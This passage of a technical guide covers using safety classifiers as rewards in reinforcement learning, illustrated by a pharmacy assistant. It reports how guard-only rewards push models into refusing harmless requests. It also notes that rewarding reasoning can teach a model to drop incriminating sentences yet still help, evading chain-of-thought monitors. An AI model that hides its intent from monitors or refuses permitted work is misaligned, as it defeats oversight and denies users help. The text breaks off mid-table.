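An overall miss rate can hide a high miss rate on one rule. Suppose 50 of the 200 violating responses in the audit were about covert medication, and all 20 of the guard's misses were among them. The guard would miss 40% of the covert-medication violations but only 10% of violations overall. Similarly, in Hu's results, ShieldGemma missed most of the harmful items in BeaverTails, a benchmark with 14 types of harm, because its own policy covers only four. The pharmacy should fill in a separate table for each rule, with enough labeled responses in each table.

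False positives need the same treatment because they tend to cluster around borderline cases. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports tests of detectors for software agents under an attacker's control. One detector wrongly flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless records but 38.7% of harmless records chosen because they looked suspicious. With attacks in 2% of records, its precision was 11.7% when the harmless records were all ordinary and 3.9% when they all looked suspicious.

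Many of a pharmacy assistant's acceptable answers look suspicious because they put a drug name next to a number. If the audit's acceptable responses are mostly about opening hours and repeat prescriptions, the 5% false-positive rate will be far too low. The pharmacy should measure the rate separately for acceptable dose answers, overdose warnings and advice on mixing tablets with food, then weight each group's rate by how often the group appears in training.

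The prompt can also cause errors. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, attached each of 250 safe responses first to a safe prompt and then to an unsafe one. The verdicts should not have changed, but Qwen3Guard's rate of "unsafe" verdicts rose by 42 percentage points and WildGuard's by 31. The rates for ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which use separate instructions for prompts and responses, barely changed. Liu and colleagues found the same weakness by replacing the response with a single blank space. Llama Guard 3 gave the blank an average 63% probability of being safe after a safe prompt, and only 16% after an unsafe one.

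The guard's verdict on a response should sometimes depend on the prompt. Advice to crush a tablet into soup breaks Rule B only if the customer has said that her father mustn't know. But a refusal is acceptable whatever the customer asked. To test whether the guard treats it that way, the pharmacy can attach the same short refusal to 100 harmless prompts and 100 harmful ones, and count the flags. If the guard flags refusals of harmful requests, the reward will penalize the refusals that training is meant to produce.

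### When the rules decide what counts as an error

Whether a flagged response is a false positive depends on the policy. In the policy-swap test, the public assistant's policy allowed quoting the dose range on the packaging and the hospital version forbade it, so flagging that response would be an error only under the public assistant's policy.

Public benchmarks disagree in the same way, and Qwen3Guard's middle verdict, "controversial", makes the disagreement measurable. A developer can count controversial content as unsafe, which the Qwen team calls strict mode, or as safe, which it calls loose mode. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives these F1 scores for the 4-billion-parameter model on two benchmarks of user prompts:

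| Benchmark | Controversial counted as unsafe | Controversial counted as safe |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 90.8% | 76.3% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.3% | 80.7% |

Both columns use the same guard and the same verdicts. Aegis has stricter labels, so counting controversial prompts as safe turns many of them into misses. OpenAI Moderation has more permissive labels, so counting these prompts as unsafe turns many into false positives. A version of the guard with only safe and unsafe verdicts scored 86.1% on Aegis and 70.2% on OpenAI Moderation, which suggests that its single boundary suited Aegis better.

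The team had few examples that people had labelled as controversial, so it used disagreement between models to assign the label. It had noticed that changing the proportion of safe and unsafe examples in the training data changed how a guard treated borderline content. It split the data into two halves and trained models on each half with different proportions, so that some leaned towards "safe" and others towards "unsafe". These models then labelled the half they hadn't seen. The team marked an example as controversial if the two kinds of model disagreed about it, and otherwise kept a plain "safe" or "unsafe" label.

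So the label marks content near the boundary these models had learned between safe and unsafe. It doesn't show which of the pharmacy's rules is in dispute, and switching modes moves the boundary for every topic at once. A pharmacy that wants to be strict about covert medication and lenient about label doses needs written rules for each.

The team's headline averages are also slightly inflated, because they use whichever mode scored better on each benchmark. A developer can choose a mode that way only with labelled examples of the policy in question. The choice mattered less for verdicts on responses, which are the verdicts a reward uses. The 4-billion-parameter model's two modes scored within about four points of each other on six of seven English benchmarks and 5.3 points apart on the seventh.

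### What calibration measures

So far the guard's verdict has been a plain "safe" or "unsafe", but many rewards use the probability behind it. A guard that answers in words doesn't return that probability directly, so developers read the scores it gave to the two label words and rescale them to add up to one. The larger number is the guard's confidence in its verdict.

A guard is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Among verdicts with a confidence of 0.9, about 90% should be correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the average gap. To calculate it, testers sort the verdicts into bins by confidence, compare accuracy with average confidence in each bin, and weight each gap by the bin's size:

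ECE = sum over all bins of (*n* / *N*) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Here *n* is the number of verdicts in the bin and *N* is the total number of verdicts. Suppose 100 of the pharmacy's 1,000 verdicts have a confidence between 0.8 and 0.9, with an average of 0.85, and 70 of them are right. The gap is 0.15 and the bin holds a tenth of the verdicts, so it adds 0.015 to the ECE. If the other 900 verdicts have an average confidence of 0.98 and 870 are right, their gap is about 0.013 and they add 0.012. The ECE is then 0.027, or 2.7%.

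A low ECE doesn't make a guard useful. If 2% of responses are violations, a guard that calls every response safe with a confidence of 0.98 has an ECE of zero and catches nothing. In a milder case from Hu, OLMo had the lowest ECE of the five models in the main ranking, 0.127, but missed 54% of the harmful items. Calculating its ECE separately exposed the problem, because it was 0.310 on harmful items and 0.063 on harmless ones. The pharmacy should split its ECE in the same way.

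### How well calibrated guards are

Liu and colleagues published the first broad study of guard calibration in 2024, covering nine guards and twelve benchmarks. Most of the guards were overconfident, and several had confidence above 90% in most of their verdicts. WildGuard had the lowest average ECE on prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge, which classifies only responses, had the lowest on responses, at 11.4%. Jailbreaks made calibration on prompts much worse. On one set of jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%.

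Newer guards aren't clearly better calibrated. Lek and colleagues tested thirteen guards and found an average ECE of 13.8% for the largest Qwen3Guard and 12.7% for Llama Guard 4, both worse than the older Llama Guard 3 at 9.5%. The lowest average, 8.75%, came from the team's own LLaDA-Guard, which compares how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" each explain the text. ECE also varied widely between datasets. WildGuard's was 2.1% on one set of responses and 23.8% on a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a mosquito.

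Guards that reason before answering can have a different problem, which is that nearly all their probabilities are zero or one. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares two guards for images and text. The one that gave only a label had an ECE of 4.3%. The one that reasoned first put 99.8% of its probabilities at zero or one, presumably because its written reasoning had already determined the answer. A developer can't make such a guard stricter or more lenient by moving a threshold. With false positives limited to 1%, the guard in the paper kept about a tenth of its ability to catch harm. As a reward, its probability would carry almost no more information than a yes or no.

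### Correcting the confidence

The simplest correction is temperature scaling, which divides the guard's label scores by a constant, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. A temperature above one makes the guard less confident. At a temperature of two, for example, a confidence of 0.98 becomes 0.875. Scaling doesn't change which label is more likely, so the table of right and wrong verdicts stays the same.

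Hu fitted one temperature for each general-purpose model and cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, which shows how overconfident the models were. Liu and colleagues had less success because they fitted each guard's temperature on one benchmark, XSTest, and applied it to all the others. Llama Guard's average ECE on responses fell from 22.7% to 19.4%, but MD-Judge's rose from 11.4% to 14.5%.

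Fitting the temperature on data similar to the test data worked better. On responses from the WildGuardMix dataset, Llama Guard 3 had an ECE of 11.1%. The XSTest temperature raised it to 13.0%, while a temperature fitted on 100 examples from WildGuardMix's training data lowered it to 8.6%. The pharmacy already has 1,000 labelled responses, so it can fit the temperature on half and test it on the other half.

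Liu and colleagues also tried contextual calibration, which needs no labelled data. It gives the guard an empty message, records which label the guard favours, and corrects later verdicts for that bias. This can change verdicts as well as confidence. It helped most guards on prompts, but raised Llama Guard 3's average ECE on responses from 24.0% to 30.6%, probably because an empty message is a poor stand-in for a long answer. Temperature scaling is the safer choice for a reward, because a reward scores responses.

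Retraining the guard is another option. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that training guards to give the same score to different wordings of the same content cut the ECE of Llama Guard models by 35–40% on BeaverTails. The 8-billion-parameter version still had an ECE of about 23% after this training.

### Choosing a confidence threshold

Calibration matters most when a developer accepts a guard's confident verdicts and sends the uncertain ones to a stronger, slower judge. Lee and colleagues checked Jev for this use before training any model with it.

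The team decided in advance to use the lowest threshold at which at least 95% of the verdicts above it were correct on 100 labelled examples. This gave 0.93. They excluded those examples from all later tests. When the company behind Jev released a new version, the same rule would have lowered the threshold to 0.86, but only because of one or two examples. The team kept 0.93, which still met the 95% requirement. With a sample this small, the threshold is likely to shift by chance.

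A threshold chosen on one kind of data may also fail on another. *UNIGUARD* set a threshold at which the guard would decide at least 80% of cases itself. On DynaBench, the guard without special training for calibration decided only 41% and would have sent the rest for review. A pharmacy that rewrites its policy should therefore check the threshold again.

Lee and colleagues then tested Jev on 1,609 human-labeled responses from WildGuardTest, the test portion of WildGuardMix. Measured by ECE, Jev was much better calibrated (0.014) than Llama Guard 3 (0.049) or WildGuard (0.056).

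Liu and colleagues had measured far higher ECEs for the same two guards, 11.1% and 15.9%, on almost the same responses. Different verdicts can't explain the gap for Llama Guard 3, because the error rates that Liu and colleagues report imply an F1 of about 71%, and Lee and colleagues measured 71.2%. The difference must lie mainly in the probabilities. The two teams may have used different instructions or read the label scores differently, and Liu and colleagues cut responses off at 500 tokens and used 15 bins. Their ECE for Llama Guard 3 is also odd because the guard was wrong on only about 9% of these responses, and overconfidence alone can't produce an ECE larger than the error rate. ECE figures are therefore comparable only within a single study.

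### Confident misses

Jev was well calibrated but still made serious errors. It passed 30 of the 267 harmful responses in the test (11.2%) as safe with a confidence of at least 0.93. It made no confident false alarms, so all its confident errors were misses.

The 95% rule could not have prevented this. Jev was confident about roughly 1,300 of the 1,609 responses and made 30 errors among them, an accuracy of nearly 98%. Most of those responses were harmless and easy to judge, so accuracy was high even though more than a tenth of the harmful responses got through. A developer who cares about missed harm should limit the share of harmful responses that the guard confidently misses.

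The other two guards did about as badly as Jev. Jev was uncertain about 19.4% of the responses, so Lee and colleagues also set aside the least confident 19.4% of each other guard's verdicts. Among the rest, Llama Guard 3 missed 29 harmful responses and WildGuard missed 33, compared with Jev's 30. The three guards tended to miss the same ones. Of the 30 that Jev missed, Llama Guard 3 missed 15 and WildGuard missed 16, but each would have missed only about three if the guards' errors were independent. Adding a second guard would therefore catch only about half of the harmful responses that Jev confidently missed.

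Raising the threshold to 0.99 reduced confident misses to 1.9% of the harmful responses, but Jev then sent 63% of all responses to the stronger judge, which removes most of the savings from using a cheap one.

The 20 violations that the guard missed are the most informative part of the audit for the pharmacy, so the pharmacists should sort them by confidence and read them all. A stronger judge could review the misses with a confidence near 0.5. If the confident misses have something in common, such as covert-medication advice written as a recipe, the pharmacy can add a borderline example to the policy, collect new responses of that kind and repeat the audit before training starts.

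## Turning the guard's verdict into a reward

Once the pharmacy knows how often its guard is wrong, it needs code that turns each verdict into a reward for GRPO. Writing that code requires deciding how to get a number from the guard, what form the number should take, which part of the model's output to score, and what to reward on prompts where safety isn't the issue.

### From a label to a number

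A guard that answers in words writes one token at a time. Before each token it gives every entry in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the label's probability comes from the logits at the position where the label appears. In the standard formula, which Liu and colleagues used in their calibration tests, only the permitted labels count. For two labels it is

*p*(unsafe) = exp(*z*(unsafe)) / [exp(*z*(unsafe)) + exp(*z*(safe))]

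where *z* is the logit of each label token. Suppose the guard gives "unsafe" 12% of its probability and "safe" 68%, and spreads the other 20% over stray words. The renormalized probability of "unsafe" is 0.12 / 0.80, or 0.15.

The code has to match the guard's output format, because some guards answer "safe" or "unsafe", others "harmful" or "unharmful", and others "yes" or "no". WildGuard fills in a short form. Lee and colleagues got two probabilities from one pass by having it write the form and comparing "yes" with "no" after both the harmful-response field and the refusal field. Jiang and colleagues added up the variants of each label, such as "safe" and "Safe", before comparing the labels. A guard with a middle label needs a third term in the denominator.

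Renormalization can also hide a failure. If the guard assigns 0.3% to "unsafe" and 0.1% to "safe", with nearly all the probability on other outputs, the formula still returns a confident-looking 0.75. The training code should therefore record the total probability of the permitted labels and treat a verdict as invalid when that total is very low.

When a guard reasons before answering, the probability of its verdict is harder to interpret, because it measures confidence given one written argument, and another sample might argue for the opposite verdict. This variation adds noise when the guard supplies the reward. *C-Instrument* (2026) depends on the same variation to train a reasoning guard by reinforcement learning, because a guard that always gave the same verdict would provide nothing to reinforce.

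Suppose a reasoning guard wrongly flags a good refusal 5% of the time, at random. In a group of eight equally good refusals, the chance that it flags at least one is 1 − 0.95^8, or about 34%. About a third of these groups would then train the model away from a good refusal. Taking the majority of three verdicts cuts the figure to about 6%, but it triples the number of guard calls, which may already be the slowest step in training. It also doesn't correct mistakes that the guard makes every time.

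Some guards avoid the problem by outputting the label first. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) describes one from Alibaba, YuFeng-XGuard, that gives its verdict in the first token, followed by an optional explanation, so the reward can be computed from that token alone.

### Zero or one, a probability, or a scale

The simplest reward is 1 if the guard passes the response and 0 if it doesn't. The main alternative is 1 − *p*(unsafe), where *p*(unsafe) is the guard's probability that the response is unsafe. Suppose two answers about covert medication have unsafe probabilities of 0.98 and 0.55. Both earn 0 under the binary reward, but the probability reward gives them 0.02 and 0.45, so the second answer is rewarded more than the first.

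Whether the reward should distinguish the two answers depends on why the guard's probability was intermediate. A probability of 0.55 is an estimate of how likely a violation is. Even if the guard is perfectly calibrated, that number doesn't measure how severe the violation would be. The second answer might be a mild violation or a serious one in unusual wording, and the reward gives it the same partial credit either way.

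Jiang and colleagues object to probabilities very near zero or one, but they add that guards that reason over a supplied policy can give probabilities that are too flat. They trained a reward model to separate slight violations from severe ones. A language model wrote stricter and more lenient versions of each rule, and they trained the reward model to score the same conversation as safer under the more lenient version. Because the rewrites often didn't follow the intended order, they kept a pair of versions only if a statistical test showed with 95% confidence that the stricter one caught more than 95% of what the more lenient one caught. Two of the researchers checked 100 of the remaining pairs by hand and found that 85% were in the right order.

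A developer can also assign fixed grades, such as 1 for safe, 0.5 for borderline and 0 for unsafe. The guard then needs a middle label, and the developer has to decide what reward it should get. Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", but the Qwen team counted it as a failure in their simplest reward. Lee and colleagues compared only the binary and probability forms, and they list scales of three or five levels as untested. For the pharmacy, grades would make sense only if the written policy defined them. For example, a reply that says plenty of people take a third tablet could earn more than one that gives a full overdose schedule, but the pharmacists would have to agree on how much more.

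### What GRPO does to the number

The choice of form matters less, and in a different way, than it first appears, because GRPO rescales the rewards before using them. For each response it computes an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes the response more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and the size sets the strength of the push.

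Suppose seven of eight answers to a prompt earn 1 and the other earns 0. The mean is 0.875, so the good answers are 0.125 above it and the bad one is 0.875 below. The average squared distance from the mean is (7 × 0.125² + 0.875²) / 8, or 0.109, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.331. Dividing each distance by the standard deviation gives an advantage of +0.38 for each good answer and −2.65 for the bad one. The table compares this group with two others.

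| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of the seven | Advantage of the eighth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven of 1, one of 0 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| Seven of 0.99, one of 0.97 | 0.9875 | 0.0066 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| Eight equal | Any | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows have the same advantages, even though the gap between rewards is 50 times smaller in the second, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. (Code that uses the sample standard deviation, with 7 instead of 8 in the denominator, gives +0.35 and −2.47 for both rows.) Recalibrating the guard wouldn't help here. When a group contains only two different rewards, any adjustment that keeps them different and in the same order leaves the advantages unchanged.

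In the pharmacy's case, the first row could be seven refusals and one recipe for hiding a sedative. The second could be eight good refusals, one of which the guard scores slightly lower because it mentions tablets by name. GRPO pushes the model away from the harmless mention of tablets as hard as from the recipe. If the difference in scores is random, these pushes mostly cancel out over many groups and only make training noisier. If the guard always scores such refusals a little lower, the pushes add up and the model learns to stop naming medicines.

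The advantage of a probability reward is that more groups produce a training signal. In the runs by Lee and colleagues on a Llama model, 92% of the groups for harmful prompts had no signal under the binary reward, compared with 70–75% under the probability reward. They also describe the binary signal as oversized, because the standard deviation in groups that had a signal was about 0.41, against 0.06 for the probability reward. But they normalized rewards within each group, which removes nearly all of that difference before it reaches the model. What the extra groups teach the model is more important, because some contain real differences in harm and others only the guard's quirks, and counting the groups with a signal doesn't show which are which.

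Binary rewards magnify mistakes too. In the pharmacy's invented figures, 10,000 rollouts contained 670 flags, of which 180 were correct. If the flags fell independently, about 43% of the groups of eight would contain at least one flag, but only about 14% would contain a correct one. Roughly two-thirds of the groups with a flag would therefore penalize only acceptable answers, and an acceptable answer that was the only one flagged in its group would get the full −2.65. In practice flags cluster on certain prompts, which changes the share, but a low false positive rate still matters more than the small reward difference might suggest.

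One way to limit the magnification is to increase the small constant that most implementations add to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. A larger constant reduces the advantages in groups whose rewards barely differ. With a constant of 0.01, the advantages in the second row of the table shrink to +0.15 and −1.05, while those in the first row hardly change.

Another option is to subtract the mean and skip the division. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) reports doing this in five training runs, though for tasks such as tool use rather than safety. The second group's advantages would then be +0.0025 and −0.0175, which restores the factor of 50.

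Jiang and colleagues normalized across the whole batch in one of their two training methods. If the batch contained only the first two groups in the table, the recipe would get an advantage of −3.87 and the refusal scored at 0.97 would get +0.16. The model would then no longer learn to avoid that refusal. The drawback is that on easy prompts, where every answer scores well, every answer gets a positive advantage.

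Before training, the pharmacy can estimate how much of the spread is noise by scoring a few hundred refusals several times with the rules in different orders and measuring how much each refusal's score changes. The training code can skip any group whose rewards differ by less than that, because the model would probably learn nothing useful from it.

Teams already remove groups with no spread. The Qwen team sampled eight responses to each harmful prompt before training and dropped the prompts whose responses were all safe or all unsafe. This saves computing time, but it also excludes prompts on which the starting model always fails, even if it could have learned to handle them later. *C-Instrument* instead drops uniform groups during training, so a prompt can return once the model's answers begin to vary.

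### The answer, the reasoning or both

Many models now write out their reasoning before the answer, so the developer has to decide whether the guard should score that reasoning too. The Qwen team scored both the reasoning and the answer. Its simplest reward gave a rollout 1 only if Qwen3Guard judged both safe. Scoring the reasoning is arguably justified if users can read it, since a model that works out a covert dose in full before declining has still revealed it.

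Guards tend to be less reliable on reasoning, which is long, informal and full of ideas that the model later rejects. On the Qwen team's benchmark of outputs from reasoning models, WildGuard had an F1 of 71.4% and Llama Guard 4 only 59.3%, while the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard reached 84.0%. The pharmacy's model might reason that crushing the tablet into soup would hide it from the father, that this is covert medication, and that it should therefore decline. A guard could easily flag that passage even though it reaches the right answer. Requiring two passes also gives the guard two chances to flag an acceptable rollout by mistake.

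A more serious problem is that training pressure can make the model's reasoning less reliable as evidence of what it is doing. A model that loses reward for writing "this would hide the tablet" can recover the reward by declining to help, or by leaving out the sentence and helping anyway. Monitors that read the reasoning would then detect the second behaviour less often, even though it had not become rarer. The Qwen team's experiments can't show how large this effect is, because both rewards scored the reasoning.

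Other developers keep the content of the model's reasoning out of the reward. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the American company Reflection trained its open model Beam on software tasks. A judge looked for cheating but saw only the final code change. Reflection monitored the reasoning for signs that the model intended to cheat, but did not use the findings in the reward. In *AlphaAlign*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) required their model to write a section of safety reasoning. They rewarded the presence of that section and the answer, but not the content of the reasoning.

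Even then, training puts some pressure on the reasoning, because the reward applies to the whole rollout and reinforces whatever reasoning came before a high-scoring answer. But making the reasoning look better than the answer deserves doesn't raise the reward. For the pharmacy, it seems better to score only the answer and hide the reasoning from customers, since this keeps the reasoning available for later audits.

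### What other prompts receive

When a prompt is harmless, such as a question about opening hours, every sensible answer is safe and earns the same reward, so GRPO has no signal to learn from. If the guard occasionally flags an answer that names a medicine, the only signal on harmless prompts trains the model to say less. The training set therefore needs a second reward for prompts that deserve an answer.

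Lee and colleagues used a pool of 12,000 prompts, 40% harmful, 30% borderline and 30% general. On the borderline and general prompts, the basic reward was 1 − *p*(refusal), which came from asking the same judge whether the response declined the request. A better version was

reward = *h* / 4 − *p*(refusal)

where *h* is a helpfulness score from 0 to 4. An answer with a score of 3 and a refusal probability of 0.02 earns 0.73, while a polite refusal with a score of 0 and a refusal probability of 0.98 earns −0.98. The helpfulness question is itself imperfect: it agreed with existing preference labels on 77% of 300 test pairs. The reward on harmful prompts runs from 0 to 1 and this one from −1 to 1, which is harmless when GRPO normalizes each group separately but would matter if a developer normalized across the batch.

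Zhang and colleagues added reward for refusing harmful prompts and subtracted it for refusing harmless ones. On harmless prompts, they also gave a bonus for answers that were more helpful than average. Beam's safety judge applied a similar rule. To pass, the model had to answer harmless requests and refuse or redirect harmful ones. Both designs depend on correct labels for every prompt, because the model learns to refuse harmless prompts that are labeled harmful.

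Jiang and colleagues avoided prompt labels by multiplying a safety score by a helpfulness score on every prompt. Suppose a full violation scores 0.05 for safety and 5 for helpfulness, a flat refusal scores 1 for both, and an answer explaining how to talk to a reluctant father about his tablets scores 0.95 and 4. The products are 0.25, 1 and 3.8, so the third answer gets the highest reward without anyone first deciding whether the prompt was harmful. This suits the pharmacy because many of its customers ask for something forbidden when something permitted would solve their problem.

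### Published uses

Only a few published projects use a guard or a policy-reading judge directly as the reward. OpenAI has done so at the largest scale, and says its main reasoning models learn its safety policies directly through a method called deliberative alignment. Reflection copied the supervised half of this method for Beam. A model receives the safety policy with a request and writes several answers with reasoning, and a judge discards any that help with a harmful request or refuse a harmless one. Another model rewrites the remaining reasoning so it no longer recites the policy. Training on these examples omits the policy from the prompt, so the model has to learn the rules.

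In OpenAI's reinforcement learning stage, a judge reads the written policy and scores the answers. *Contemplative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) credits this method with better resistance to jailbreaks and fewer refusals of acceptable requests. OpenAI's later safe-completions reward for GPT-5 has the same product form as Jiang and colleagues' reward.

Beam's judge was given whatever context the task required. This included the plain request hidden inside the attack for a jailbreak, and the earlier conversation and the unsafe action for a task with tools. Reflection's policy determined which harms the training covered, but the report doesn't say that the judge was given the policy.

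NVIDIA has used safety classifiers to prepare training data rather than to supply the reward directly. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a classifier helped sort responses into pairs for training a reward model, such as a safe answer and an unnecessary refusal of the same harmless prompt. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a classifier removed unsafe responses from data for supervised training. The classifier's mistakes can still affect the trained model through this data, but training doesn't optimize the model directly against the classifier.

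AlphaAlign, which has no guard or written policy, labels each prompt as harmful or harmless and checks whether the answer matches any of a list of stock refusal phrases. This check takes almost no compute, but it can't show whether an answer that isn't a refusal is safe.

| Project | Judge | Rules during training | Reward form | Reported effect on refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* | Qwen3Guard | Frozen list of harm categories | 0 or 1; in a second version, helpfulness with penalties | Guard alone: almost all test prompts refused. With helpfulness: slightly fewer refusals than before training |
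| Lee and colleagues | Jev or WildGuard | Frozen question about harm | Probability; 0 or 1 in some runs | With Jev's probability, refusals of difficult harmless prompts fell from 29% to 16–26% on Llama and rose from 18% to 48–77% on Qwen |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | Language model that sees the context | Frozen pass-or-fail rule | Pass or fail | Refusals of harmful requests rose 8.3% and answers to harmless ones fell 10.5%, in relative terms |
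| Deliberative alignment | Language model that reads the policy | OpenAI's policy, apparently fixed | Judge's score | Fewer refusals of acceptable requests |
| Safe completions | Grader for adherence to a written policy | OpenAI's policy, apparently fixed | Adherence × helpfulness | Safe partial answers in place of some flat refusals |
| Jiang and colleagues | Reward model that reads the policy | Five policies, with separate results for each | Safety × helpfulness | Helpfulness scores higher than with two other judges in online training, but lower than with Llama Guard 3 in offline training |
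| Zhang and colleagues | List of refusal phrases | No written policy | Fixed bonus or penalty, plus helpfulness | Fewer refusals of harmless prompts |

The refusal results are hard to compare because the projects used different models and test prompts. Even within one study, the same reward from Jev had opposite effects on two models. Beam's loss on harmless requests was largely temporary. When Reflection later merged its safety-trained model with another, answers to harmless requests rose by 9.9% and refusals of harmful ones fell by 4.4%.

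Almost all of these runs kept the rules fixed. The main exception is Jiang and colleagues, who gave their reward model a different written policy for each of five settings, including a children's publisher in the Arab world and a public prosecutor's office. In all five, their online training method produced models that were more helpful but less safe than models trained with a general Llama model as the judge. The helpfulness scores were 4.7 to 4.9, against 3.0 to 4.1.

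Deleting a rule from the policy changed the same reward model's verdicts much less than explicitly permitting what the rule had banned. On responses that broke one rule, the model returned "unsafe" 84% of the time when the policy contained that rule. Deleting the rule lowered that rate by 12.5 percentage points, while replacing it with explicit permission lowered it by 71. If the pharmacy's hospital version allows doses above the labelled maximum, its policy should explicitly permit them instead of just leaving out Rule A.

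However, varying the policy between runs doesn't teach a model to follow whichever policy it is given. In Jiang and colleagues' formulas, the reward model receives the written policy but the trained model receives only the user's prompt, so each trained model presumably learned one policy. Reflection changed a judge's instructions in the middle of a run, but the aim was to catch new ways of cheating on software tasks as they appeared. *AdaGuard* varied the order, labels and number of the rules in its training data, but it trained a guard rather than an assistant.

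To build one assistant for both customers and hospital pharmacists, the pharmacy would have to include the written policy in the assistant's prompt, vary it from prompt to prompt, and have the guard score each answer under the policy in its prompt. All eight answers in a group would need to share a policy, or GRPO would reward some for being scored under more lenient rules. No run in the table is reported to have done this. The better-supported option is to train the two assistants separately, with one fixed policy per run. A policy-conditioned guard still saves work, because the second run needs a new policy and a new audit but not a new guard.

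## Keeping the trained model from refusing too much

A refusal almost never breaks a content rule, so a safety classifier nearly always passes it. A model whose only reward comes from the classifier can therefore score better by refusing more often, even when the policy allows an answer. The usual remedies are to penalize refusals and to train on questions the model should answer.

### Why refusing pays

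In the pharmacy's invented audit, the guard wrongly flags 5% of acceptable responses. Suppose it never flags a refusal, and a response gets a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it's flagged. The policy allows the model to tell a customer how many painkillers an adult can take in a day. But quoting the packaging earns 0.95 on average and refusing earns 1, so the reward favours refusing.

The difference is only 0.05, but nothing in the reward pushes the model back towards answering. Suppose four of the eight responses in a GRPO group answer the question and four refuse. In 81% of such groups, the guard passes all eight, so the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing. In the other 19%, the guard flags at least one answer, so all four refusals score above the group's average. Whenever this question changes the model, it therefore makes refusing more likely. The drift slows as refusals take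 over, because the guard has fewer answers left to flag, and the KL penalty may halt it.

Training only on harmful prompts also teaches the model to refuse too much, and does so more directly, because refusing is a safe response to all of them. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) saw this in their early runs for *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*. The safety reward quickly reached its maximum, the responses became much shorter, and the model began refusing harmless and ambiguous prompts too.

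A judge that ranks responses against each other can also favour refusals. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), a paper on models that use software tools, describes four responses to one harmless request. The reward counted how many of the others each response beat. The best answer, which drew on the files the model could see, earned 2.5. A refusal came second with 2.0, ahead of two weaker answers, although the judge's instructions favoured helping in borderline cases. Because the refusal scored above the group's average of 1.5, GRPO would make it more likely.

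### How large a penalty for refusing

The simplest correction is to subtract a penalty, *c*, whenever the model refuses, so that a refusal earns 1 − *c*. The right size for *c* depends on how often the guard flags an answer to each kind of question. These figures are again invented:

| Question | Guard flags an answer | Average reward for answering | Preferred behaviour wins when |
|---|---|---|---|
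| Allowed and ordinary | 5% | 0.95 | *c* is above 0.05 |
| Allowed but borderline | 40% | 0.60 | *c* is above 0.40 |
| Forbidden, with a violating answer | 90% | 0.10 | *c* is below 0.90 |

A borderline question might be how to mix a crushed tablet into yoghurt for a father who knows it is there. A penalty of 0.20 would teach the assistant to answer ordinary dose questions but still refuse the yoghurt question. Any penalty between 0.40 and 0.90 gives the right behaviour in all three rows.

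In general, *c* has to be larger than the guard's worst false positive rate on allowed questions and smaller than one minus its worst miss rate on forbidden ones. That range can be narrower than the overall averages suggest. In the earlier breakdown by rule, the guard missed 40% of the covert-medication violations, which lowers the upper limit from 0.90 to 0.60. If it missed 70% of the violations written as recipes, the limit would be 0.30 and no single penalty would work. The pharmacy would then have to improve the guard or penalize refusals only on prompts the model should answer.

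These limits come from comparing average rewards, and GRPO shifts them by dividing by the standard deviation. If *c* is only 0.02, refusing an ordinary question has a higher average reward than answering it, 0.98 against 0.95. But 81% of groups split evenly between answers and refusals have no flags. In those groups, answers earn 1 and refusals earn 0.98, and GRPO turns that gap into advantages of +1 and −1. Training therefore favors answering overall. On the borderline question the shift is smaller, and *c* still has to be about 0.35.

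Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found this sensitivity with a different penalty in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*. Their models could look up safety rules before answering. To encourage lookups only when needed, the team tried subtracting 0.1 from a full reward of 1.5 when a model looked up the rules on a harmless prompt. In fewer than 50 training steps, the model stopped looking them up on harmless prompts.

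In theory, restricting the penalty to harmless prompts removes the upper limit, but the model still has to tell which prompts are harmless. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a reward for a model that reads images and text, with one weight for safety and another for a penalty on refusing harmless inputs. When the two weights were about equal, the model swung between refusing too much and complying with unsafe requests. The remedy was a much larger safety weight. That seems sensible for a model that often misjudges prompts, although it brings back some of the pressure to refuse.

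### The Qwen3Guard experiment

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* reports the most direct test of a guard as a reward, with and without a correction for refusals. The Qwen team used Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), an algorithm closely related to GRPO, to train Qwen3-4B, a small model that can either write out its reasoning first ("thinking" mode) or answer immediately ("non-thinking" mode). Every training prompt was a plain or disguised harmful request from the WildJailbreak collection. Filtering left 13,700 samples for thinking mode and 6,700 for non-thinking mode.

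The guard-only reward was the 0-or-1 verdict on the reasoning and the answer together. The hybrid reward added a helpfulness score, *h*, from a separate reward model called WorldPM:

- the lower of −10 and *h*, if the reasoning or the answer is unsafe
- the lower of −5 and *h*, if the response is a refusal
- *h*, for anything else

This reward penalizes refusals by scoring them −5, while violations score −10. If a safe answer has a helpfulness of 0, a refusal is halfway between a safe answer and a violation, so *c* is 0.50. If a safe answer scores 5, *c* is 0.67. Both values would fall within the pharmacy's range of 0.40 to 0.90.

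The team evaluated safety separately with Qwen3-235B, a large general model, and WildGuard, a different guard from the one that had supplied the reward. WildGuard also identified refusals. All figures in the table are percentages. Arena-Hard compares answers to open-ended requests, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Safe, by Qwen3-235B | Safe, by WildGuard | Refusals | Arena-Hard wins | GPQA |
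|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Without thinking** | | | | | |
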